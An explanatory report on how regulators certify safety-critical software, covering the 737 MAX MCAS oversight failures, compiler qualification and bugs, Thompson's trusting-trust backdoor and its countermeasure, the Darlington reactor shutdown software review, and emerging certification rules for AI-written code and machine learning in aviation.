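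Boeing selected and managed the employees who acted for the FAA, and some of them knew important things that the agency's specialists did not. In 2019, MSDN Magazine pointed out that the documents submitted to the FAA still gave the stabiliser movement as 0.6 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff had known of the enlarged MCAS, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training had not. In a January 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those training officials about the change.

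So the FAA had information about MCAS, but that information hadn't reached everyone who needed it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, made this its main theme in October 2019. It found that Boeing's certification documents gave scattered details of MCAS instead of presenting it as a complete, integrated function, and that Boeing hadn't adequately updated its analyses as the design changed. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate.

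The panel also thought that if FAA technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a special review of this new use of the stabiliser. That review might have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main pitch control. The panel's view is unusually direct evidence for requiring such understanding, although it concerns a decision the FAA never got to make. The panel reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who performed delegated work, and recommended that authorities assess an aircraft's functions as a whole rather than one change at a time.

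The majority staff of the House transportation committee published a harsher report in September 2020, after an 18-month investigation. They found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Several of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but Boeing didn't tell the agency. In 2013, Boeing staff thought that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training, so they proposed describing it outside the company as part of an existing system, and an employee acting for the FAA agreed.

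The House report blamed commercial pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment by Boeing and grossly inadequate oversight. Its investigators were particularly struck that Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the aircraft had complied with the rules, and they took this as proof that the rules needed repair. That seems right, but concealment also accounts for some of the failure, because even good review rules work badly when reviewers have an out-of-date description of the system.

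### What US law changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it works and how it can fail. The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and the law bars the manufacturer from interfering with that employee's work. The FAA must also assign its own safety advisers to these employees.

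Congress also barred the FAA from delegating approval of a critical design feature until the agency has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. Had this rule applied to MCAS, the FAA would have had to ask why Boeing expected pilots to react in time. The answer would still have depended on whether Boeing disclosed the simulator test, so the duty to disclose matters as much as the review.

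The law did not change DO-178C, and the FAA still lists its 2017 circular on airborne software as active. Leaving the standard unchanged was probably right, because programmers could have traced every line of MCAS to its requirement without learning that the requirement was dangerous.

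## How certification treats code written by a machine

Avionics programmers write source code, and a program called a *compiler* translates it into the machine code that the aircraft's processor executes. People can trace every line of the source code to a requirement, but hardly anyone reads most of the machine code. Aviation authorities have therefore been approving machine-written software for decades, and this practice is the closest older precedent for AI-built AI.

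Certification authorities let a developer either check a tool's output or *qualify* the tool, which means gathering evidence that people can rely on its output without checking it.

### Checking the output or qualifying the tool

DO-178C determines which tools need qualifying, and a companion document, DO-330, describes how to qualify them. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that the committee kept DO-330 separate so that other industries could use it too.

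The amount of evidence required depends on what a faulty tool could do and on the level of the software it helps to build. The table shows the resulting tool qualification levels (TQLs), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. Its source is LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, a guide by a company that sells testing tools.

| What a faulty tool could do | Example | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
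|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: insert an error into the airborne software | A code generator | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss an error, when the developer also uses its results to skip other work | A test tool that replaces other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss an error | A program that checks code against a company's coding rules | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

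Suppose a test tool searches a program for calculations that could divide by zero. If the developer uses it only for that search, it counts as an ordinary checking tool. If the developer also uses a clean result to justify leaving out other tests, Levels A and B require more evidence that the tool works, because a fault in it defeats two safeguards at once.

At TQL-5, the user has to show that the tool meets their needs in the environment where it will run, which Pothon notes is possible without any information from the tool's developer. TQL-4 adds a description of everything the tool does, some detail about its architecture, and evidence that it meets its requirements. Qualifying a code generator takes about as much effort as developing the airborne software. Evidence of a tool's behaviour is therefore enough when other checks might catch its mistakes, but a tool that could put an unnoticed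 error into an aircraft needs evidence of how it works internally.

For a code generator, that means writing down every rule by which it translates a model of the software into source code, reviewing those rules, and testing that the tool follows them. The developer can then skip much of the review of the generated code. But Pothon stresses that a code generator can't verify the model, and one that follows its rules will still turn a dangerous model into dangerous code. Unlike DO-178C, DO-330 also requires validation, which means users have to check that their requirements for the tool are complete and relevant to the work it will replace.

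A developer can also start with a modest claim, running the tool at TQL-5 alongside the other checks and recording what those checks find. If some of them never find an error, the record can help to justify dropping them and qualifying the tool at TQL-4. This is an attractive way to build trust in the tool, but it takes a long record. If the other checks find nothing in 300 programs, the developer can be 95% confident only that the tool lets an error through in fewer than about 1% of programs.

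Qualification covers a tool's use on one particular system, and any change to the tool requires working out what to check again. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of an actively developed software verification tool, warns that each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need a new qualification. AI companies also replace their models often, so a developer who qualified one would probably have to keep using an old version.

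EASA (2026) restated the principle for AI tools in a September paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors. If somebody fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that fits the risk.

### Why compilers usually go unqualified

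Drone makers worried that DO-178C would force them to buy expensive certified compilers. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the bodies behind the standard (RTCA and EUROCAE), replied in *FTP1052 Complier Clarifications* (2019) that it would not. A compiler is acceptable for a product once the developer has met all the product's verification objectives. Many developers have used GCC, a free compiler, for Level A software.

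This works because developers test the compiled program. If a compiler mistranslated the gear warning's `height_ft < 500` as `height_ft <= 500`, the test at exactly 500 feet would fail, just as it would if the programmer had made the mistake. The compiler is accepted only for the product tested, and changing its version or settings can invalidate earlier tests. Any ready-made code the compiler adds to the program needs the same evidence as the rest of the airborne software.

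Compilers can also add instructions that match nothing in the source code. Suppose a program looks up one of the last five altimeter readings. Some compilers insert a check that the requested position is between one and five, plus instructions for what to do if it isn't. Tests can run every line of the source code without running those instructions. Developers must find and verify such additions at Level A, but not at lower levels.

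Nobody has to read the whole machine program to do this. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016) follows an approach in which engineers identify the code they can't trace to the source and verify that part. The study covers only one version of AdaCore's compiler for one type of processor, so this evidence is narrow. In *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska (2015) describe a tool they developed for an Airbus control system to help with the tracing. Certification authorities accepted their method at Level A.

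### What random testing found in compilers

Compilers have bugs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version printed a different answer from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. The advantage of this method is that nobody needs to know the right answer beforehand.

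Over three years the researchers reported 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used free compiler. Readers can't use these counts to rank the compilers, because the researchers concentrated on GCC and LLVM and stopped testing most commercial compilers after finding a few bugs. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which marks bugs serious enough to delay a release.

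"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports that every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Several of these compilers were in routine use for safety-critical systems. One version of GCC miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true. In GCC and LLVM, 23 of the bugs appeared even with *optimisation* turned off. Optimisation is the process in which the compiler rearranges code to make it faster, and programmers often assume that they can avoid such bugs by turning it off.

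The researchers also added their random programs to the compilers' existing test suites. This barely increased how much of the compilers' code the tests ran, but the random programs exposed bugs that the existing suites had missed. Tests can run a line of code many times without including the combination of inputs that makes it fail.

These compiler bugs are less alarming for aircraft than they sound, because Csmith deliberately produces unusual code and avionics developers test the compiled program against its requirements anyway. If compiler bugs often got past those tests, they would probably appear in accident reports, but Rushby traced essentially all flight software failures to bad requirements. The bugs are still a good reason to keep testing compiled programs, even when the compiler is popular.

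Another way to gain trust in a compiler is to prove it correct. The developers of CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, used a computer to check a mathematical proof that its translations preserve the meaning of the source code. Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time to test CompCert. They found six bugs in the front end, the part that reads the source code, that caused the compiler to produce wrong code. The proof did not cover the front end at the time.

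Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number, so it can go no lower than −32,768. The developers' description had left out this limit, so their proof was valid for a processor slightly different from the real one. The assembler, the next program in the chain, caught the mistake.

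The researchers found no wrong-code bugs in the middle part of CompCert, which transforms and optimises the program, although they had found such bugs in every other compiler. CompCert's main developer responded to the reports partly by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. This is strong evidence for proof as a method, and it also shows that the places to look for the remaining faults are the parts outside the proof and what the proof assumes about the world.

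### A compiler that hides its own corruption

Accidental flaws are easier to deal with than deliberate ones. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described how a compiler could carry malicious code that appears nowhere in its source. The attack works because programmers usually write a C compiler in C, so they need an existing copy of the compiler to compile the next one.

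He began with a harmless example. Programmers write a vertical tab as `\v`, and somebody has to program the compiler once to translate this into character number 11. After that, the programmer can replace the number in the compiler's source code with `\v` itself, because the existing compiler already translates it. Each later version of the compiler gets the number from the compiled version before it, even though the number no longer appears in the source code.

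The attack works in the same way:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, when it compiles the program that checks passwords, it also makes that program accept a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a further change, so that when the compiler compiles itself, it inserts both changes into the new copy.
3. The attacker compiles this source code once, installs the result, and deletes both changes from the source.

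Anyone who now reads the source code of the compiler or the password program will find nothing wrong, but if they recompile either one, the corrupted compiler puts the malicious code back. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code could protect people from untrusted code. He added that he could have corrupted other programs that handle programs, or even a processor's built-in instructions, where the changes would be harder to find.

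*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a way to check a suspect compiler using its source code and an unrelated second compiler. You first compile the suspect's source code with the second compiler. The result will contain different machine code from the suspect, because a different compiler produced it, but it should behave as the source code specifies. You then use that result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect does only what its source code specifies, the new output should match the suspect exactly.

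Wheeler proved that if the two match bit for bit, and certain assumptions hold, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code. One assumption is that the second compiler doesn't contain the same malicious code, though it can have other faults as long as they don't affect this job. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a date stored in the file. Wheeler demonstrated the method on GCC and two other compilers.

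Thompson was right that reading the source isn't enough, but he was too pessimistic. People can detect the hidden code without reading any machine code if they have a second compiler that the attacker hasn't tampered with. They still have to read the source, because an exact match shows only that the compiler does what its source says, and the source could itself be malicious.

The test also needs a tool that always produces the same output from the same input. AI coding systems may write a different program each time, so comparing programs from two of them bit for bit would show very little. A developer could run both programs and compare their outputs, as Yang and colleagues did, but this could miss a change that an attacker had designed to appear only for one secret input.

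### Proofs that a small program can check

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, which gives people a reason to trust the output of a system they don't understand. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and a small program at its core checks every step. The check is the same whether a mathematician or an AI system wrote the proof. In late 2026, Lean accepted proofs written by AI systems.

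A mathematician who can't follow one of these proofs can still have excellent reason to believe that the theorem is true. But somebody has to confirm that the formal statement says what people think it says. Suppose a team wants to prove that an aircraft never descends below 500 feet on a certain route, and writes this in Lean as

height − 500 ≥ 0

If the team has declared the height to be a natural number, a whole number that can't be negative, Lean's subtraction stops at zero. At 300 feet, the calculation gives 300 − 500 = 0, and the statement is still true. Lean would accept a proof of it, but the team would learn nothing about the aircraft from that proof. An expert can spot this mistake by reading one line and the definitions it uses, which is far less work than following a long proof. CompCert's faulty description of the processor was a similar mistake in a real system.

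Avionics researchers had already applied this idea to tool qualification. A *model checker* searches for ways a system could violate a safety rule. If it finds one, it returns an example that an engineer can check. Most return no evidence when they conclude that the system is safe, even though they are complicated programs with faults of their own. In *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, Mebsout and Tinelli modified the model checker Kind 2 to produce a proof that a much simpler program can check.

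One of their examples is a component whose output starts at 1. At each later step, the output is either its previous value or the sum of two inputs, whichever is larger. The rule is that the output must be positive whenever both inputs are. A proof needs two parts:

- At the start, the output is 1, which is positive.
- At every later step, the output is at least as large as the sum of the inputs, which is positive if both inputs are.

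Finding such an argument for a real system can take an elaborate search, but the checking program only has to confirm the steps. If the search has a bug, at worst it produces a proof that the checking program rejects. Kind 2's developers can therefore change the search without having to show again that it is reliable.

The proof is still about Kind 2's internal version of the system, and the translation into that version could be wrong. Mebsout and Tinelli compared this translation with one by JKind, a tool that a different team had written in a different programming language. The two tools are unlikely to contain the same bug, but agreement between their translations doesn't guarantee that either is right.

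Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues tried both routes to qualification in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*. They prepared the evidence to qualify the model checker, Kind 2, and showed that a developer could instead check its output with a qualified proof checker. An AI system could similarly write a program together with a proof that the program meets its formal requirements, and a developer would need to qualify only the proof checker. People would then have to understand the requirements very well, because even a correct proof that MCAS met its specification would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes.

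### AI-written avionics code

No aviation authority appears to have published a position specifically on AI-written source code by early December 2026. EASA has come closest with its September statement on tools. Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, listed trustworthy AI tools as a separate part of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA also proposed its first detailed AI specifications that month, but left generative AI for a later extension. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that added other techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

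ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes a draft international standard for safety-related AI, ISO 22440, which has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The standard is general rather than specific to aviation.

The existing rules are fairly clear that a developer can use an AI system to write avionics code without qualifying the system, as long as the developer reviews and tests the code in full, as if a person had written it. An AI reviewer that looks for extra bugs doesn't need qualification either, as long as it doesn't replace any other check.

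Qualifying the AI system would be very hard. A code generator follows translation rules that its developers can write down, review and test. A language model has no such list, and its input may be a loosely worded request. Until somebody finds another kind of evidence, developers will have to verify the code the model writes, so AI may make avionics software much faster to write but not much faster to approve.

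This gives companies a strong reason to use AI for the checking as well. DO-330's supporting material discusses using a qualified tool to check an unqualified one. Pothon explains that the developer must consider whether a single error could affect both tools. Separate teams and development processes and different technical methods help prevent this, while shared software libraries can make such an error more likely.

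Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in one function out of 1,000, and a checking tool misses one mistake in 100. If their failures are independent, a mistake gets through in one function out of 100,000. But suppose a fifth of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that both tools share, so that the checker always misses them. The chance becomes

0.001 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.000208

That is about one function in 4,800, or roughly 20 times as many mistakes, even though neither tool has become less accurate on its own average tasks.

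Independence is hard to judge in advance. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong answer to a test. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which several versions of one program shared a substantial number of errors. Language models have learned from much of the same public code, so they probably resemble those versions more than they resemble unrelated compilers.

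In the gear warning example, an AI system that misreads "either ... or", as the programmer did, may also write tests that expect no warning when both conditions are true, so the faulty program will pass. A second session with the same model could easily repeat the misreading. The developer would be safer having a person work out the expected results from the requirement before seeing the AI system's code or tests.

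## The review of the Darlington nuclear shutdown software

In 1989, Canada's nuclear regulator got a power company to make this kind of independent comparison for the finished program that shuts down the reactors at the Darlington station, east of Toronto. The regulator withheld the station's licence until the work was done. One team wrote down what the software should do, another worked out from the code what it did, and a third compared the two.

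For *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) interviewed people on both sides, who still disagreed about how much of this had been necessary.

### What the software did

Each of Darlington's four reactors has two independent shutdown systems. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. Each system has three computers with their own sensors, and it acts if two of the three signal a shutdown. The computers repeat their calculations about 20 times a second.

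These were the first safety systems in a Canadian nuclear plant to run on software. The two programs had about 26,000 lines, mostly FORTRAN and Pascal, although published counts differ. Many of the lines were comments. Craigen and colleagues asked for an exact count and learned that the program for the rods had only about 2,500 executable lines.

Ontario Hydro, the provincial power company, operated the station. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had developed the shutdown systems, and the Atomic Energy Control Board licensed them.

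### Why testing did not satisfy the regulator

The regulator told Ontario Hydro in 1982 that it had no objection in principle to shutdown by computer, but asked for a system as simple as earlier designs. In 1985, its auditors found that the developers were not always following their own plan and had started coding before the specification was issued. By 1987, the regulator was unsure whether the software met its requirements, and hired David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Queen's University in Ontario.

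The developers had already tested the software extensively, but the regulator wanted more. Asmis, who was a senior official there, explains why in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*. If a reactor's containment building withstands 1.15 times its design pressure, engineers can expect it to withstand lower pressures too. Software has no such continuity, so correct answers for two nearly identical inputs don't guarantee a correct answer for an input between them.

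Ontario Hydro also ran 7,000 random tests, each simulating one of six kinds of accident. If the software passed them all, the company could be 95% confident that the software would fail in fewer than about one in 2,300 such accidents. The company needed each shutdown system to be unavailable less than a thousandth of the time, so testing could come much closer to demonstrating the required reliability than it can for aircraft. But the result applies only to accidents like the simulated ones, and it doesn't help anyone judge a later change to the code.

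Parnas wanted the software redesigned. Ontario Hydro and AECL refused, because the code had a good history and rewriting it might introduce new errors. Their argument was reasonable, but evidence against the software was growing. Experts in four other countries advised the regulator that there might be a serious problem, and in November 1988 Ontario Hydro's own internal review found that the software did not meet its original design standards.

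In January 1989, the regulator held that the software was not "reviewable", meaning that an outsider could not establish from the code and documents whether it was correct. Parnas proposed a detailed inspection to break the deadlock, and the two sides agreed on the procedure in May.

Ontario Hydro had some reason to complain, because nobody had told it beforehand how good the shutdown software had to be. Paul Joannou, who worked there, says in NIST's *Proceedings of the Digital Systems Reliability and Nuclear Safety Workshop* that there was no widely accepted definition of what was good enough for such software.

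### How the tables worked

Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011) describe the procedure in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*. AECL led the first team, which rewrote the requirements as mathematical tables. The other two teams, led by Ontario Hydro, derived tables from the code and compared them with the requirements.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the original requirement is "Signal a trip when the coolant pressure reaches 10.5 megapascals, and clear it when the pressure falls below 10.3." A trip is an order to shut down. The gap between the two figures stops the signal from flickering when the pressure hovers near the limit. The first team might write this requirement as follows.

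| Required: coolant pressure p | New trip signal |
|---|---|
| p ≥ 10.5 | On |
| 10.3 ≤ p < 10.5 | Same as before |
| p < 10.3 | Off |

*Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* (Lawford and Wassyng, 2012) requires that no two rows of a proper table apply at once and that one row always apply. The English sentence doesn't specify what to do at 10.4, but anyone who fills in the table has to decide.

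The second team starts from the code, which might look like this:

`limit := 10.5;`
`if trip then limit := 10.7; end if;`
`trip := (p >= limit);`

The programmer has added the 0.2 margin instead of subtracting it. The team doesn't need to notice this, because its job is to describe what the code does. The team has to eliminate `limit`, which exists only inside the program, and express the new signal in terms of the pressure and the old signal. If the signal was off, it comes on at 10.5 or above. If it was on, it stays on only at 10.7 or above. Combining the two cases gives another table.

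| Actual: coolant pressure p | New trip signal |
|---|---|
| p ≥ 10.7 | On |
| 10.5 ≤ p < 10.7 | The opposite of before |
| p < 10.5 | Off |

The third team then looks for pressures at which the tables differ. At 10.6, the signal should stay on, but the program would switch it on and off at every pass. At 10.4, the program would cancel an existing trip that should continue. A tester who raised the pressure from normal to 10.6 and checked only the first response would have seen a correct trip. The comparison covers every pressure, so nobody has to guess which one will expose the mistake.

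The teams finally presented their results to the regulator at meetings chaired by an independent consultant. Richard Taylor, who reviewed the material for the regulator, redid many of the proofs himself. When his results differed from Ontario Hydro's, he asked why.

The method also deals with a weakness of ordinary reviews. Parnas (2005), in *Document Driven Testing and Inspection*, points out that reviewers find it easier to approve something than to search for subtle errors, and that nobody reviews the approval. A table is much better evidence of understanding than a signature, because a reviewer can't produce the table without working through the code, and somebody else can check it.

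### Effort, cost and errors

The inspection took an estimated 35 person-years, according to Craigen and colleagues. At one point, 25 to 30 people were working on it. They did almost all of the work by hand, using Microsoft Excel to lay out the tables. Alan Wassyng, a contractor on the project, was hired for six weeks and stayed for nearly ten months. The specifications, code and proofs for each shutdown system filled 25 three-inch binders.

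Estimates of the cost of verification vary widely. Craigen and colleagues put the cost of the computer systems at about 16 million Canadian dollars, a quarter of which (about $4 million) was for verification. In *Parnas Tables*, Kelly puts the cost of verification at more than $18 million. Kelly worked on the verification, but his figure appears to assume 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour, which is far more than 35 person-years.

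The delay probably cost more than the work. Craigen and colleagues estimate that problems with the shutdown software delayed the licence by at least two or three months and perhaps by a year, with interest costing $20 million a month. Ontario Hydro had expected to save $1 million by using computers. It considered going back to conventional hardware, but getting the parts would have taken a year.

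In his 2005 lecture, Parnas reports 218 discrepancies in a nuclear plant's software, evidently Darlington's, after six years of careful testing. Most did not affect safety, and the developers changed the code only for those that did. Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that the review found one major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documentation, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. But Dominic Chan of AECL, who led the work on the requirements, thought the proofs had added little beyond convincing the regulator.

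These accounts can be reconciled. The inspection found many small disagreements and very few dangerous ones, so it probably made the software only slightly safer. But it gave the regulator good grounds for believing that the software was safe, which years of audits and tests had not done. Rick Hohendorf, who led Ontario Hydro's work on the code tables, found some of the rules frustrating but valued the inspection because it forced people to look closely at the code. In his experience, nobody outside the development group normally did.

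### A licence with conditions

The teams finished inspecting the rod system in November 1989, and the regulator allowed the station to operate at low power. It issued a full-power licence in February 1990, after the teams had inspected the second system.

By then everyone involved thought the station should run, but the regulator was still unhappy with the code. In its letter of February 23, the regulator called the software acceptable for the present but "unsuitable in the longer term", and required a redesign. Ontario Hydro first had to propose a way of agreeing on a standard for the new version. Until the redesign, the licence allowed no changes to the shutdown systems, because the regulator thought checking even a small change might mean repeating the whole inspection.

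JPMorgan's reviewers had also approved a model on condition that somebody would improve it later, and nobody did. The Canadian condition was much harder to ignore, because Ontario Hydro could not modify its software until it complied. But the cost of delay put pressure on the regulator as well as the company, and the regulator licensed software that it wanted replaced.

### The redesign

AECL and Ontario Hydro wrote the new standard together, with comments from the regulator, and tried it on a smaller project first. They rebuilt the shutdown software during the 1990s, using tables from the start. They checked the design against the requirements and then the code against the design, which replaced one very large comparison with two smaller ones.

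They also adopted *information hiding*, a principle that Parnas had published in 1972. Programmers confine each decision that is likely to change, such as how to read a particular sensor, to one part of the program. A reviewer can then check that part without studying all the others. The new program for the rods was easier to review but longer, with about 40,000 lines including comments, compared with roughly 22,000 before.

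Lawford and Wassyng report that software tools helped prove about 70% of the more than 200 blocks in the new designs. Engineers wrote arguments for the rest by hand, including parts that depended on timing. They also repeated the automated proofs by hand, because the regulator would not rely on a tool that could miss an error. The tools still made later changes much easier to check, since engineers could rerun all the proofs overnight.

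The regulator chose a slice of the finished software and had the developers walk through it, instead of examining everything as it had before. Wassyng and colleagues think this was enough because the developers couldn't predict which slice it would choose, and because the regulator already trusted the people and the process.

### Was it worth the trouble?

Kelly, the harshest critic, complains that the regulator ordered a rewrite after the company had spent a huge amount of money proving its software correct. He sees no increase in safety from that spending. He describes one subroutine with only 34 executable lines whose tables took up about 21 pages.

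He also doubts that the reviewers were rested enough to find subtle mistakes. Parnas's instructions called for quiet time to think, with evenings and weekends off. Kelly worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year, and his breaks were usually trips to a convenience store for snacks. Tired people can fill in tables mechanically, which would defeat the purpose of having them do it. Taylor's independent proofs gave some protection against this.

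Kelly also objects that the proofs left out important parts of the real system, including the compiler and the timing. Asmis says the regulator trusted the tools that turned the code into machine instructions because of their record in service, and checked them only through testing. That trust looks a little generous given the faults that random testing later found in compilers.

Defenders of the method blame much of the cost on its late start. Lawford and Wassyng argue that any formal method would have been hard to apply to software that its developers had never meant to verify. Parnas thought rewriting the code first would have reduced the work.

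Neither point removes the limit on size. If 35 person-years covered about 26,000 lines, a million lines would take about 1,350 person-years at the same rate. Even at Darlington, nobody formally inspected the software that controls the reactor from moment to moment. Asmis writes that the techniques were "simply too intensive" for that software.

A nuclear station can fail in more ways than anyone can guard against individually, but a fairly simple system can detect signs of danger and shut the reactor down. If that system is separate from the control software, it can still act when the control software fails. Wassyng and colleagues therefore want regulators to require this separation, and they warn that combining safety with control makes a system too complex to guarantee.

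Keeping a safety system small takes some discipline, because people tend to add to it. Darlington's programmers had written extra code to make the software check itself. Parnas thought some of this code was meaningless and made the program harder to follow, and AECL eventually agreed to remove it.

The approach also depends on features of reactors that many other systems lack. The shutdown computers can detect danger from a limited set of measurements, such as pressure and neutron levels, and can respond safely by shutting down the reactor. Shutting down an airliner in flight would not make it safe.

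## How aviation regulators are adapting certification to machine learning

The Darlington teams could put the shutdown rules into tables because those rules depended on a few measurements, such as pressure. Nobody can write a similar table for finding a runway sign in the pixels of a camera image, so aircraft and avionics makers want to use neural networks for such jobs. Since 2019, regulators and industry committees have been working out what evidence could replace a readable program.

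Neither Europe nor the United States appears to have finished specific rules for certifying machine learning in aircraft by early December 2026. Europe's drafts and the FAA's case-by-case agreements both start with networks that stop learning before they enter service, and exclude them from the most critical functions for now. Developers have to show where their data came from and how well the network performs, but they do not have to explain individual weights.

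### Where DO-178C breaks

In DO-178C's chain from requirements to code, the high-level requirements still work for a neural network. An engineer can write that the software must recognise a runway sign within 75 metres, and a tester can check whether it does. The low-level requirements are harder to apply because they have to be detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them.

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) proposed training the network first and then treating the finished network as the low-level requirements. A programmer can easily turn it into code because it consists of simple arithmetic. But a reviewer can't do much with it, because no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.0317 rather than 0.0417. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence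 Safety Assurance* (July 2024), the links between levels of requirements "are broken" when a system has learned its task.

Structural coverage has the opposite problem, because developers can achieve it too easily. The code that runs a network consists mostly of loops like this one:

`for i in 1 .. n loop total := total + weight(i) * x(i); end loop;`

The computer executes the same lines of code whether the image shows a sign, shows a cow or is blank. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code. The undocumented maintenance mode in the gear-warning program would have shown up as a line that no test had run, but a network that has learned to ignore signs in snow has no such line.

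A developer might instead treat the weights as configuration data, like a table of airport altitudes. But DO-178C requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from such data, and Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network.

### A runway-sign detector at three levels

The same researchers, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, tried out their approach on a hypothetical system that uses a camera to read airport signs while the aircraft taxis. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* describes three versions of the system.

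| Version | What it would do | Software level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's aid | Read signs aloud | D | Researchers concluded that it could meet every objective |
| Safety monitor | Warn about a "do not enter" sign, then brake if the pilot doesn't react | C | Researchers built a prototype in a later study |
| Autonomous taxiing | Help steer an aircraft that has no pilot | A or B | Researchers left it for future work |

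For the pilot's aid, they used 500 images from a flight simulator, keeping 30% for testing, and added about 50 real frames from online videos. The network had to detect signs with at least 95% precision, and it exceeded 99%. When early versions failed, it was usually because there were too few training images of some condition or because labels marked a sign's position inaccurately. The researchers corrected the data and retrained the network without needing to know which weights had been wrong.

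The network could reach Level D largely because that level leaves out the objectives it would have failed. Level D developers don't have to produce low-level requirements or measure structural coverage, and Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge how much this helped. These exemptions are legitimate, because they also apply to conventional software at Level D, and a pilot who hears the wrong sign read out can check it through the windscreen. But the result gave little reason to expect that a network could pass at higher levels.

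For Level C, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, ran two different networks side by side and added a small program to block the output when the networks disagreed. Of the 23 objectives they examined beyond those of Level D, they met 14 directly and covered four more by testing the network model instead of the finished program. They justified the other five, including traceability and statement coverage, by arguing that the second network and the blocking program made up for the missing evidence.

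Collins Aerospace has since taken a real function through part of the process. The function recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA agreed on a method for showing that the network complies with its regulations. Cofer works for Collins, so this is not a neutral account. The function is also only Level D, and engineers can presumably run the old algorithm on the same inputs and compare the answers, which they can't do for the sign detector.

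Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA, the European regulator, to grant its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. It is unclear whether EASA met that date.

### What EASA has proposed

EASA has two proposals under way. It published the first, notice of proposed amendment NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. The notice contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, drafted in response to the EU's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second notice, which would apply the specifications to particular parts of aviation, was planned for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

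The other proposal is Issue 3 of EASA's Concept Paper on AI, published on June 3, 2026, with comments due by August 12. It is technical guidance rather than draft regulation, and it covers more techniques and more automation than the notice. EASA does not appear to have adopted either document by early December. In the meantime, it handles early applications by setting conditions for each project, based on earlier issues of the Concept Paper. EASA described Issue 2, from March 2024, as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance.

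EASA sorts systems by the role people play. Its numbered levels are separate from software levels A to E, which depend on how severe a failure would be. The first example in the table is invented, and the last three are the versions of the sign detector.

| EASA level | Relationship between system and person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system analyses information with no link to a decision | Counting the signs in old recordings |
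| 1 | The system helps a person who decides | Reading signs aloud |
| 2 | The system decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Braking, with the pilot able to override |
| 3 | The system operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Taxiing without a pilot |

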